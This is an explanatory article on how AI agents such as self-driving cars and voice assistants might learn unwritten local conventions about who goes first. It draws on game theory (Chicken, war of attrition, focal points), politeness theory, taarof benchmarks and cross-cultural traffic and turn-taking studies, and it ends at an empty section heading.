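# How AI agents can learn local, unwritten conventions about who goes first

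## What is an unwritten convention about who goes first?

People often have to settle who goes first at a narrow gap in the road, at a doorway, in a queue or in conversation. They usually do it in a second or two, without a sign or an official, because they share habits about whose turn it is. Few of these habits are written down, and some differ from one town to the next. Self-driving cars, robots and voice assistants now meet people in the same situations and also have to get the order right.

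A simple case is a hill street where parked cars line both sides and leave room for one car in the middle. One driver is coming up, another is coming down, and they reach the gap at about the same time. No sign gives either driver priority. Either could pull in behind the last parked car and lose a few seconds. If neither does, they end up nose to nose or collide.

1News' *No room to pass* (2025) asked New Zealand's transport agency who should give way when parked cars leave too little room for two cars to pass. Neither the Road Code nor the Land Transport Act settles it, and the agency advised drivers to slow down, look, and give way where necessary. Kirsty Vincent, who heads driver training at the AA, a motoring association, said that a driver with parked cars on their side waits, since they would have to cross the centre line to get by. She said no specific rule applies when cars are parked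 on both sides, but on hills the car coming up goes first, a habit left over from when manual cars struggled with hill starts.

### Right of way, courtesy and what lies between

*Priority* is the right or accepted claim to go first when two parties cannot both go at once. To *yield*, or give way, is to let the other party go first. A claim to priority can rest on law or only on what everyone in the area accepts. Whether the uphill car's claim has legal backing depends on the jurisdiction.

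In California, the uphill rule is law. Under section 21661 of the California Vehicle Code, where a road on a slope is too narrow for two vehicles to pass, the descending driver must yield and, if necessary, back up. According to the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, this is because the vehicle facing downhill has more control when reversing up the hill. An international treaty, the *Convention on Road Traffic*, sets the same rule for mountain roads and steep roads like them, except where the climbing driver has a lay-by just ahead. It also lets states prescribe something else for particular roads. Britain's Highway Code is less strict. Rule 155, in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, advises drivers on single-track roads to give way to anyone coming uphill "whenever you can", and cites no statute. In New Zealand, going by Vincent's account, the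 uphill rule seems to be a custom that driving instructors pass on.

Where the law assigns right of way, it does so mainly by placing a duty on the other party. The *Convention on Road Traffic* defines giving way as not continuing, or not setting off again, if doing so might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. Under the New South Wales road rules, which the legal database AustLII publishes, a driver who faces a give-way sign at a narrow stretch must slow down and, if necessary, stop for oncoming vehicles, or risk a fine. Such a sign on the hill street would settle who goes first.

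A driver who has priority but waves another car through is being courteous, since nobody could have demanded it. The California DMV recommends giving up the right of way when that will help prevent a collision, and warns drivers never to assume that others will yield to them. A driver therefore can't tell from the legal right of way alone who will go first.

Unwritten conventions are somewhere between the two. Where only custom gives priority to the climbing car, police won't fine a descending driver who goes first anyway, but the climbing driver will be annoyed and may already have started moving.

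### Conventions and norms

A *convention* is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, where another regularity would have served as well. The standard account comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) drew on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition in full. It applies to a population whose members keep meeting the same kind of situation, and it has five conditions:

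1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. People have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Some incompatible regularity exists that everyone would prefer all to follow, if all but one were following that one instead.

Lewis also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the conditions hold, knows that the others know, and so on. The usual example of a convention is driving on the right. It is a good rule only where other people follow it, and driving on the left would work just as well if everyone did it.

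Uphill-first fits less neatly, because there are reasons for it (hill starts, control in reverse). It can still count as a convention if arbitrariness comes in degrees, as Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, and later Cailin O'Connor, argue. In their view, the degree depends on such things as how likely a solution is to emerge. That seems the right way to treat priority on a hill, since letting the descending car go first would also work but is less likely to become the custom. Tyler Burge made a different objection to Lewis, that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. A driver who has never lived elsewhere may take uphill-first for common sense and so never think to mention it to a newcomer.

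A *norm* is a pattern of behaviour that people expect of one another and think one ought to follow. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains social norms in terms of expectations and conditional preferences. *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, by Bicchieri and Sontuoso, describes two kinds of expectation. An empirical expectation is a belief that others will behave in a certain way, and a normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do. The preference is conditional because a person wants to comply given these expectations, and may well stop wanting to if the expectations fail.

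Bicchieri holds that following a social norm often conflicts with self-interest, while following a convention doesn't. Cutting into a queue would get you to the counter sooner, but you stay in line because you think the others are waiting their turn and would object if you didn't. The descending driver who sees the other car already coming through the gap isn't tempted to go first. The economist Peyton Young also uses people's outrage at a queue-jumper to illustrate norms, but he finds many gradations between norms and conventions. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, since anyone who breaks one goes against what other people want and can expect reproach. Margaret Gilbert replied that this is only a tendency, and that people could in principle keep a convention going without minding breaches. Customs about priority on the road seem to have features of both, because it is in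 your interest to follow them and people honk if you don't.

The difference matters to anyone trying to learn a custom by watching. Bicchieri retells an anthropologist's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help and leave them owing a favour. A norm of reciprocity shaped much of their behaviour, but an observer who counted acts of reciprocity would have missed it.

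A *locale* is a place or community where people share a convention. It may be a country, a single valley, a university campus or the regulars at a bakery.

### The hill street as a game

The usual model for a meeting like the one on the hill is the *Chicken game*, a two-player game in which each player prefers to go first but both going is the worst outcome. Each driver can go or yield. If one goes and the other yields, the one who goes gets 2 and the one who yields gets 1, because of the short wait. If both yield, neither moves and each gets 0. If both go, each gets −10. The table lists the climbing driver's payoff first.

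| | Descending driver goes | Descending driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing driver goes | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| Climbing driver yields | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The numbers are illustrative, but their order has some support. In *Coordination*, the economist Robert Sugden (2005) ranks the outcomes the same way for two drivers approaching a crossroads, reasoning that if both slow down, they still have to settle who goes first. Strictly speaking, this ranking makes it what some theorists call a leader game. In textbook Chicken, two drivers race at each other to see who swerves, and you would rather both swerve than be the only one who does. On the hill street, if you are going to yield anyway, you would rather the other driver went.

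Suppose first that there is no convention. Neither driver can tell what the other will do, and each in effect tosses a weighted coin. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver goes. Then going earns −10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 − 12*p*, and yielding earns 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), which is *p*. If one of these were larger, a driver would simply choose it every time, so drivers randomise only where the two are equal:

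2 − 12*p* = *p*, so *p* = 2/13, or about 15%.

Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium because both players randomise and neither can do better by changing only their own odds. The expected payoff is also 2/13, or only about 0.15. In roughly 72% of meetings both drivers yield and nobody moves. In 26% exactly one goes, which is what both want, and in a little over 2% they collide. Even if both drivers used the best shared odds, 3 in 26, the average payoff would rise to only 0.17.

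If everyone follows the rule that the car driving uphill goes first, the climber gets 2 and the descender gets 1. A driver who is in each role equally often then averages 1.5, nearly ten times as much as before. Nobody gains by breaking the rule, because a climber who also yields gets 0 instead of 2, and a descender who also goes gets −10 instead of 1.

The rule also meets Lewis's requirement that each party wants the *other* to conform. The waiting descender gets 1 if the climber goes and 0 if the climber hesitates. This requirement fails in textbook Chicken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Sugden's rule that whoever already possesses a thing fights for it and the other party gives in. That rule is also an equilibrium, but the party who gives in would prefer that the possessor gave in too, so it isn't a convention in Lewis's sense. Sugden takes this as a reason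 to widen the definition.

"The downhill car goes first" would also give everyone 1.5, but the two conventions conflict when a driver from an uphill-first town meets a driver from a downhill-first town. Half the time, the uphill-first driver is climbing, so each driver believes they have priority, both go, and both get −10. The other half of the time, the uphill-first driver is descending, so each believes the other has priority, both yield, and both get 0. The average is −5. Drivers with no convention got 0.15, so a wrong convention is worse than none, because drivers who follow one act with a confidence that strangers tossing coins don't have.

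Going is the better choice only if the chance that the other driver also goes is below 2/13, so a driver needs to be about 85% sure that the other will yield. A payoff of −10 understates how bad a collision is. If the payoff for a crash is −*C*, the threshold becomes 2/(*C* + 3). When *C* is 1,000, the threshold is about 1 in 500, and the driver needs to be 99.8% sure. People who share the convention still average 1.5, however bad a crash would be, while the mismatched pair's average drops to −500.

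A visitor who doesn't know the custom can always yield. In either town, the visitor then gets 1 when the other car has priority and 0 when the visitor has priority, because nobody moves. The average is 0.5, far better than −5. But always yielding also lowers the locals' average in these meetings from 1.5 to 1.

The table assumes that each driver chooses once, without seeing what the other does, but real meetings last several seconds. Drivers slow down, watch each other, flash their lights and change their minds, so most mismatches would end in hard braking and anger rather than a crash. The −5 is therefore too low as a forecast, but the ranking (shared convention, then none, then opposite ones) stays the same as long as the outcome when both drivers go is bad enough.

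### Why the slope can settle it

The slope determines which driver goes first, even though it doesn't affect the payoffs in the table and the climbing driver is no more eager to go first than the descending one. Several people have explained why this happens, in rather different settings.

The economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Schelling called such solutions focal points. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* describes his classroom experiments of this kind. Grand Central is a focal point because people expect other people to think of it, even if it is no better a place to meet than any other.

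A visible difference between two drivers can work like a coin toss that both of them see. Robert Aumann formalised this idea as correlated equilibrium. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two people want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Their average payoff is 2/3 each if they randomise separately and 3/2 each if one coin toss decides for both. Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf think we should treat conventions in general as correlated equilibria. The slope is a shared signal like a traffic light, except that nobody had to install it.

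Biologists found something similar in animals. John Maynard Smith considered two animals contesting a territory, each of which can play Hawk (fight) or Dove (back down). He added a strategy he called "bourgeois," which is to play Hawk if you are the owner and Dove if you are the intruder. Maynard Smith (1989) wrote in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* that a discernible asymmetry such as ownership can settle the contest by convention, without fighting. This strategy is evolutionarily stable, which means that once a population has adopted it, no rare alternative can spread. The owner doesn't have to be stronger or need the territory more. *Mice in social conflict show rule-observance behavior enhancing long-term benefit* cites butterflies, damselflies and social spiders that retreat from a resident regardless of the resident's fighting ability.

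By the same reasoning, "the intruder wins" is just as stable, but *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* notes that it is rare in nature. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* says that to explain this, theorists have to include some real difference between owners and intruders, such as owners valuing the territory more. Something similar has probably happened on hills. The two conventions are equally good in the table, but the Californian statute, the treaty and the British advice all favour the climber, probably in part because of hill starts and reversing. A small practical advantage can decide which convention a place adopts, even if expectations alone would keep it going afterwards.

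A difference can settle who goes first only if both parties can see it and agree about who is on which side. The colour of the cars doesn't help if both are grey. Slope can also fail. If the gap is at the bottom of a dip, both drivers are going downhill, so a strict uphill-first rule makes them both wait. If it is at the crest of a hill, both are going uphill, so the rule sends them both into the gap.

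Drivers then need another cue. Sugden describes one in "Spontaneous Order", which Collins (2013) quotes at length in *Spontaneous order*. Sugden's route to work crossed a bridge too narrow for two vehicles. When he first faced the problem, he expected, by analogy with "first come, first served", that whoever was closer to the bridge when the drivers came into view of each other would go first, and he was right. He claims that conventions generally spread by analogy, from one situation to others that resemble it. Those that take root fastest prevail, since a convention reinforces itself once clearly more people follow it than follow any rival. He thinks perfectly rational players with no experience of how other people behave would have too little information to decide what to do.

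But cues can conflict, since the closer car may be the one coming down the hill. For unsigned one-lane bridges, Vincent offers another rule in 1News, that the driver with the better view should let the other through. A newcomer therefore has to learn which cues override others, and an analogy that is obvious to one driver may not occur to another who grew up elsewhere.

### Winning by commitment

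A driver can also go first without any convention, by making it plain that he is going. The Nobel Prize (2005) committee considers the analysis of two-party bargaining Schelling's earliest major contribution, and one of his best-known ideas is that a party can gain by limiting its own options. If the descending car is already in the gap, or visibly isn't slowing down, the climber gets 1 by waiting and −10 by going, so he waits whatever the local custom is.

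This works only if the other driver sees the commitment in time and believes it. It is also dangerous for every driver to learn, because two drivers who both commit to going get −10 each.

On the hill street, a commitment to yield also works. A driver who pulls in and stops where the other can see it gets a guaranteed payoff of 1, more than six times the value of the coin toss, and the other driver gets 2. This is a decent choice for a driver who doesn't know the custom, as long as the other driver notices, although it would be the loser's move in textbook Chicken.

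### What a machine has to learn

An AI agent driving one of these cars follows a *policy*, a mapping from what it observes (the slope, the distances, the other car's speed) to what it does. In *imitation learning*, engineers train the policy to reproduce recorded human actions. In *reinforcement learning*, they train it by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, such as the payoffs in the table. In *self-play*, an agent trains by interacting with copies of itself. On the hill street, two copies might settle on downhill-first as easily as on uphill-first. If they settled on downhill-first, they would average 1.5 with each other but −5 with drivers in an uphill-first town.

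## How do people signal, offer and refuse priority?

In the seconds before they reach the gap, the two drivers on the hill street signal their intentions mostly by how they drive. A driver offers priority by slowing early and pulling in behind the last parked car, or claims it by holding a steady speed down the middle of the road.

### Slowing, stopping short and edging forward

An explicit signal, such as a wave, a horn or a headlight flash, communicates without changing how the sender moves. An implicit signal is part of the sender's own movement, which other people can read as a clue to what the sender will do next. Braking for a pedestrian, for example, slows the car and also suggests to the pedestrian that the driver has seen them.

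In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, the human–computer interaction researcher Barry Brown (2024) lists five basic elements of movement: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Drivers combine them to make and accept offers, show urgency, make requests and display preferences. By slowing early, a driver offers priority while the other party still has time to accept, and pedestrians start to cross sooner when a car brakes early and hard. Stopping a car's length before the gap leaves the other driver room to come through. A driver can also claim the next turn by edging forward, slowly enough to stop if the other driver doesn't accept.

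Any movement reveals something about what a driver intends. Risto, Emmenegger and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Vehicle Interfaces*, watched road users at urban intersections and found that they also move in certain ways to communicate. The meaning of such a movement depends on the shape of the road, what else is happening there, and culture. A car may slow down to yield to a pedestrian, or because its driver has seen a queue further ahead. Lee (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're stopping for*, tested whether pedestrians could tell the two apart and whether flashing headlights or a pulsing band of light would help them.

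### How often do people wave, flash or honk?

People rarely signal, offer or refuse priority explicitly, at least on ordinary city streets. For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) sent observers to six crossing places without traffic lights in Leeds, Munich and Athens, with one watching the pedestrian and another watching the driver. They recorded 701 encounters in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approached the same space at about the same time. No driver honked, and two flashed their lights. In the roughly two-thirds of encounters with a record of the driver's hands, about 4% of drivers made a hand gesture. About 6% of pedestrians gestured.

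Road users got most of their information from how others moved. At a zebra crossing in Munich, where pedestrians have priority, 73% of vehicles slowed for the pedestrian and 55% stopped. At another spot in the city, where people crossed without a zebra crossing, none of the 25 vehicles slowed or stopped. Around 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching traffic. About half of the pedestrians questioned afterwards in Leeds and Athens said they had used information from the vehicle but none from the driver.

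These counts don't show that a self-driving car can do without gestures. The observers stopped recording eye contact after a pilot because they couldn't be sure when it happened, so the counts don't measure how much a glance contributes. The roads had a speed limit of 50 km/h, or 30 in one direction at one site, and the team avoided rush hour. Lee and colleagues expect more explicit signals on slower roads, at short distances and when two parties are stuck, which fits the hill street fairly well.

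Nissan hired social scientists to work out how an autonomous car could drive in a socially acceptable way, and its researchers filmed four-way stops in California. In *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 account of the project, Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin report that pedestrians and drivers there often negotiated when the order was unclear. In one sequence, a woman declined her turn by holding her partner back and waving a driver on. The driver returned the turn by waving back, and the couple crossed.

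The written rule at these junctions is that cars go in order of arrival, but Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin point out that it is not obvious who arrived first when two cars stop at different distances from their lines, or never quite stop. Drivers also break the rule in a way that others accept. When a crossing car blocks the path of the next driver in line, a third driver whose path is clear may cross at the same time, ahead of their turn. The researchers called this "piggybacking", and the engineers were keen to program it, since their software already kept track of the queue. They had much less use for observations that depended on understanding what people were doing. In another clip, two women step into the road, stop and point, plainly working out where to go. The waiting driver sees that they aren't about to cross and drives on.

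### The intention indicator

Nissan's group also proposed a strip of programmable lights visible from the front and side of the car. They first imagined that it would replace waves and glances and let the car negotiate with other road users. That required perception and quick adaptation far beyond what the car could then do, so they settled for a strip that displays what the car is about to do and called it the Intention Indicator. They tried it on a remote-controlled toy car inside their building, once with colleagues they had told to cross, linger or jaywalk, and once with whoever walked past. Nissan put a version on a concept car at the Tokyo Motor Show in October 2015.

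Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin acknowledged that American rules restrict coloured signalling lights on the front of a car, and that a light strip may add little because drivers communicate mainly by moving. A more basic problem is that a new signal has no definite meaning until people share a convention about it. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own in which participants rated the same combination, a pulsing light with a fast sound, as the best signal for both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving". A pedestrian who misread that signal could step in front of a moving car.

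### Stops that people misread

A self-driving car also communicates by moving, whether or not its designers planned it. *The Trouble with Autopilots* (Brown and Laurier, 2017) uses public videos of Tesla's and Google's cars to study how other drivers make sense of them, and suggests ways to make the cars' actions easier to read. Brown later worked with Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen of Nissan on 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, mostly by enthusiasts filming from the back seat. *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (University of Copenhagen, 2023) describes one of their cases. A family of four is standing at the kerb of a residential street, with no marked crossing. The car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car moves off, and they jump back onto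 the pavement. The passenger winds down the window to apologise and explains that the car is self-driving.

The car was both too cautious and too bold within 15 seconds, so neither was the underlying problem. It slowed, which looked like an offer, and the family refused. It then stopped for 11 seconds, which looked like insistence, so they accepted, and the car took the offer back. Judging by the video, nobody had programmed it to make an offer.

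In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes a related problem he saw at American four-way stops. Self-driving cars stop and take a very long time to decide whether to go. When one does set off, it sometimes does so at the same moment as another car and stops again, leaving human drivers unsure whether it is going. His colleague Hannah Pelikan, who has filmed self-driving shuttle buses, says that human interaction has no "time-out mode". People in front of a stopped vehicle still have to decide what the stop means, even if engineers may think of stopping as the neutral choice.

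None of this shows how common such misreadings are, because the researchers studied their clips closely but did not count failures per mile, and people may be more likely to post videos in which something goes wrong. The cars have also changed. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that the company's taxis, once very cautious, now pull away the second a light turns green. People may have less time to wonder about a car that moves more briskly, but they still need to be able to tell what it is about to do.

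### Working out what a wave means

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how people get from a signal to what its sender means. In "Meaning" (1957), he argued that someone means something by an act when they intend it to affect another person, partly through that person's recognising the intention. If you see a driver brake, you can infer that the car will stop without supposing that the driver wanted to tell you anything, but a wave works only if you see that the driver means you to respond to it. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), Grice added that listeners assume a speaker is being cooperative, which includes being relevant, truthful and as informative as necessary. When the words alone don't meet that standard, listeners look for a further meaning that does, which Grice called an implicature.

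The phrase "after you" has no verb and states nothing. But if someone says it at a door you are both about to go through, you take it as an offer to let you go first, because who goes first is the only relevant thing they could mean. If you have just pushed in front of them, an offer would be pointless, so you hear a reproach.

The meaning of a raised hand also depends on what the driver is doing. It means "go" from a driver who has stopped, and "thanks" from one already coming through the gap you left. A headlight flash is even less specific by itself, since it only draws your attention to the car. If the car is slowing, the driver is probably offering you the gap, and if it is holding its speed, the driver is probably telling you to stay out of it. Drivers in different countries also expect different things of a flash. A machine that classified the flash or the hand correctly but ignored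 what the car was doing would often conclude the opposite of what the driver meant.

Grice's theory doesn't explain why anyone would refuse a gap they want, but Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson address that kind of question in *Politeness* (1987). Their theory is based on *face*, the public self-image that everyone wants to keep. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to be free from imposition. Taking the gap imposes a wait on the other driver. Offering it is also an imposition, because the other driver has to respond and incurs a small debt by accepting. The Ik mended their roofs at night to avoid such debts. Refusing an offer may look like a snub.

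Brown and Levinson estimate how much care an act calls for by adding the social distance between the parties, the hearer's power over the speaker, and how big an imposition the act is in that culture. When two strangers meet at a narrow gap, only a few seconds are at stake, so a lifted finger is enough. Going through a door ahead of your boss takes no longer, but your boss has more power over you, so you may want to hang back or wait to be told to go. The linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto objected in 1988 that the theory puts too much weight on individual freedom. She argued that politeness in Japanese has more to do with acknowledging your place in relation to others. If she is right, a robot that only minimises imposition will still be rude in some places.

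### What a standoff costs

Suppose both drivers have stopped at the gap and each hopes the other will give way. Going first rather than second is worth *V* to each driver, and each loses *c* for every second of waiting. The standoff ends when one concedes. This is the *war of attrition*, which Maynard Smith devised to model animals that display at each other until one leaves.

There is no fixed length of time that both should wait. If everyone conceded after exactly three seconds, you could hold out slightly longer and win every time. In the symmetric equilibrium each driver therefore concedes at random, at some constant rate *r* per second. Consider a driver who is deciding whether to hold out for another short moment *dt*. Waiting costs *c dt*. The other driver concedes in that moment with probability *r dt*, which would be worth *V*. The driver is willing to do either only if the cost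 equals the expected gain:

*c dt* = *r dt* × *V*, so *r* = *c*/*V*.

If *V* = 4 and *c* = 1, going first is worth four seconds of waiting, and each driver concedes at a rate of 1/4 per second. The standoff ends when either driver concedes, so it ends at a rate of 1/2 per second. It lasts 2 seconds on average, and about 8% of standoffs last longer than five seconds. Each driver wins half the time, for an average gain of 2, but loses the same amount by waiting, so on average the waiting cancels out the whole value of going first.

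A clear early signal avoids the standoff. If one driver pulls in before reaching the gap, the other goes straight through and gets the full 4. The driver who yields gets 0, which is also the average payoff from the standoff, so yielding early leaves that driver no worse off on average. A convention such as uphill-first also prevents the standoff, and it shares the gains more evenly. Drivers who are each favoured half the time average 2.

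The signal has to be quick to read. If a driver takes half a second to notice that the other has conceded, then at the rate above there is a 12% chance that the driver also concedes in that time, leaving both waving and neither moving. If noticing takes two seconds, the chance is 39%. A car that is slow to recognise an offer therefore creates standoffs even with drivers who are happy to let it go first.

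A signal also has to be believable. A wave takes almost no effort and doesn't bind the person who makes it, so game theorists would call it cheap talk. *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users*, by Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling, brings this idea into a traffic model where each party pursues its own interest, whereas most earlier models gave them shared goals. A wave that gives priority away is still believable, because a driver who waves you through and then goes anyway risks being in the crash. A gesture that claims priority is less convincing, because everyone who wants to go first has a reason to make it. Stopping short is better evidence than either gesture, because it takes a moment to get moving again.

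Real drivers vary in patience, contrary to the model's assumption, and one who is in no hurry will usually yield early. At a doorway, two people may instead compete to go second. Each wants to hold the door, so the winner is the one who gets the other to walk through, and both lose more time the longer they wait, just as drivers do.

### Offers that people don't mean literally

In Iran, such exchanges follow *taarof*, a Persian etiquette of ritual offers and refusals in which people often say something other than what they mean. At the end of a ride, a taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time," but the polite reply is to insist on paying. Taarof also covers priority. People offer others their place in a queue, hesitate to speak first, and leave the best seat to whoever is most senior. Seniority can also settle who goes through a door first, although people may refuse before accepting.

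In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can follow taarof, the Persian custom of ritual politeness. They wrote 450 role-play scenarios, with some variations supplied by GPT-4, and had five native speakers review them. Each scenario gives a place, two roles, some context and an opening line for the model to answer. In one, a professor points a student to the bigger and better chair. Taarof is expected in 70% of the scenarios and would be out of place in the rest, as when an employee brings the CEO a traditional drink to try. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the researchers' written expectation, and it agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 50.

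The researchers gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people as well. The table shows the percentage of acceptable replies.

| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five language models | 34–42 | 76–93 |

The models did about as well as people who didn't know the custom. General politeness didn't help. A standard classifier rated 84.5% of the replies from one model, Llama 3, as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of its replies were right where custom called for taarof. Non-Iranians also mistook ritual insistence for aggression. In one scenario, a host kept offering a chocolate after it was refused, and one participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

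Writing the prompts in Persian raised scores on the taarof scenarios by 11 to 33 points, so the models already had some of the knowledge. But a model can give an acceptable answer for a bad reason. Claude 3.5 Haiku turned down the last seat on a crowded bus because, it said, ladies should be offered a seat, but the custom in that scenario doesn't depend on gender. It would presumably get a similar case with two men wrong more often, and in matched scenarios it scored 46.4% when the other person was a woman and 32.7% when the other person was a man.

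Training helped a lot. On 105 held-out test scenarios, Llama 3 initially scored 37.2% where taarof was expected. Twelve worked examples in the prompt raised this to 57.6%, and fine-tuning on good replies raised it to 59.0%. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, raised it to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score. The score where taarof was out of place also rose, from 63.0% to 70.4%, so the model hadn't just learned to refuse everything. But GPT-4 wrote many of the training pairs and also graded the test, so part of the gain may come from learning to write replies that GPT-4 rates highly. The models all date from 2024, and newer ones may well start higher.

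The benchmark tests one written reply at a time. It doesn't test whether a model can keep up an exchange over several turns, or tell a first refusal, which calls for another offer, from a final one. It also leaves out tone of voice, posture, and the length of pauses. Two people at a door in Tehran can use all of these cues, and a robot there would have to interpret them within a second or two. The scenarios also state who is senior to whom, which the robot would have to work out for itself.

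## How much do these conventions differ from place to place?

Conventions about who goes first can differ between places in three ways. Two places can have *opposite conventions*, as when the uphill car goes first in one town and the downhill car in another. They can share a convention but have *different thresholds*, such as how small a gap in traffic people will step into, or how long a pause lasts before someone else speaks. They can also attach *different meanings to the same signal*, so that flashing your headlights means "you go first" in one country and "I'm going first" in another.

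An agent whose threshold is slightly off will seem a little slow or pushy, but one with the wrong convention will go exactly when it should wait. Averaging the possible conventions wouldn't be safe either, because an agent that averaged driving on the left and driving on the right would drive in the middle of the road.

### Opposite conventions

Laws in different places sometimes set opposite rules, such as which side of the road to drive on or who has priority at a roundabout. The *INTERACTION Dataset* (2019), a collection of vehicle movements filmed from drones, includes one roundabout each from the United States, Germany and China. At all three, the nominal rule is that entering cars yield to cars already going round. At the Place de l'Étoile in Paris, entering cars have priority because they come from the right.

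Opposite unwritten conventions can be much more local. In and around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, drivers going straight often let the first oncoming car turn left in front of them when a light turns green. This *Pittsburgh left* reverses the legal order, since Pennsylvania requires the turning driver to yield. The usual explanation is the area's hills and many two-lane roads. Where there is only one lane each way, a car waiting to turn left holds up everyone behind it, so an oncoming driver who waits a few seconds can free a whole line of cars. That driver may confirm the offer with a wave or a flash of the headlights.

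People also speak of a "Boston left" or a "New York left", but these can mean a less cooperative move, in which the turning driver darts across before the oncoming car gets going, whether or not the oncoming driver meant to yield. The turning car follows much the same path in both cases, so to tell them apart an observer has to notice whether the oncoming driver held back on purpose.

A custom like this matters even if only a minority of drivers follow it because, as on the hill street, going is the better choice only if the other driver is very unlikely to go too. A self-driving car new to Pittsburgh should therefore pull away slowly and watch the first car in the opposite lane, even if only some drivers there turn first.

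### Pauses in conversation

Differences in thresholds may be smaller than they seem. Anthropologists had reported that the timing of turns in conversation varies a great deal between cultures. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) tested this in ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages. It measured the time between a yes-or-no question and the response in video recordings of informal conversation. The average was 208 milliseconds, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at 469.

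In all ten languages, people tended to avoid both overlaps and long silences. They also responded faster when they were confirming rather than disconfirming, and when the questioner was looking at them. Stivers and colleagues concluded that the turn-taking system is universal and that local differences are only a matter of degree. They think people are so sensitive to tempo that a difference of a quarter of a second feels like a different style of conversation. Evidence from sign languages supports their view, as *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* cites the same typical response time for them, about 200 milliseconds.

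The range may be wider than it is among the original ten languages. For Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, *Expanded transition spaces* gives an average gap of 750 milliseconds over 62 questions and answers, about one and a half times the Danish average. The paper advises caution because its methods differed from those of Stivers and colleagues. The method can make a large difference. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later study of 24 languages in which the average gap was 59 milliseconds, about 150 milliseconds shorter than the average for the original ten. That difference is more than half the difference between Danish and the ten-language average.

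Even so, the case for a shared system with modest local differences looks strong to me as far as timing goes—

but a small difference can still mislead people. Because a "no" tends to take longer than a "yes", a listener may take a delay for reluctance. The average Danish pause is nearly half a second longer than the Japanese one, so a voice agent with Danish timing might seem to a Japanese listener to be working up to a refusal.

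### Gaps in traffic and red lights

Some differences between pedestrians are far larger. Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, filmed pedestrians at three sites with crossing lights in Strasbourg, France, and four in Nagoya, Japan, all with a 50 km/h speed limit. They analysed 5,445 crossings. Pedestrians crossed against the red light in 41.9% of the Strasbourg crossings and 2.1% of the Nagoya ones. Among people who reached the kerb while the light was red, the figures were 76.3% and 5.7%.

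These figures measure whether people obey a light, which isn't quite the same as who goes first, because someone who crosses an empty road on red doesn't take priority from anyone. The study also covers only one city in each country, and Pelé and colleagues recommend repeating it elsewhere in France and Japan.

A more direct test is to measure how large a gap between cars people need before they cross. Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo crossed the same two-lane street in virtual reality. The cars drove at 30 km/h, with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds between them. When people crossed alone and without a zebra crossing, the median gap they accepted was 6.5 seconds in both cities.

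The Tokyo participants were somewhat more cautious in other respects. They waited a median of 12.7 seconds before crossing, compared with 9.5 in Saarbrücken, and let more gaps go by. Among people who had waited equally long, the average accepted gap was about 0.2 seconds longer in Tokyo. Unlike real streets, the virtual street kept road design, speed and traffic the same for both groups, but people may take more chances when the cars can't hurt them.

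Together, the two studies suggest that places can differ a lot in whether people follow a rule but much less in how they judge a gap. This conclusion is tentative because the European cities were in different countries and the tasks also differed.

Comparable figures for drivers are harder to find. The *INTERACTION Dataset* includes roundabouts in three countries that have the same rule, but only one roundabout per country. If drivers yielded less at one of them, a researcher couldn't tell whether the reason was the country or the roundabout.

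### The same signal, read differently

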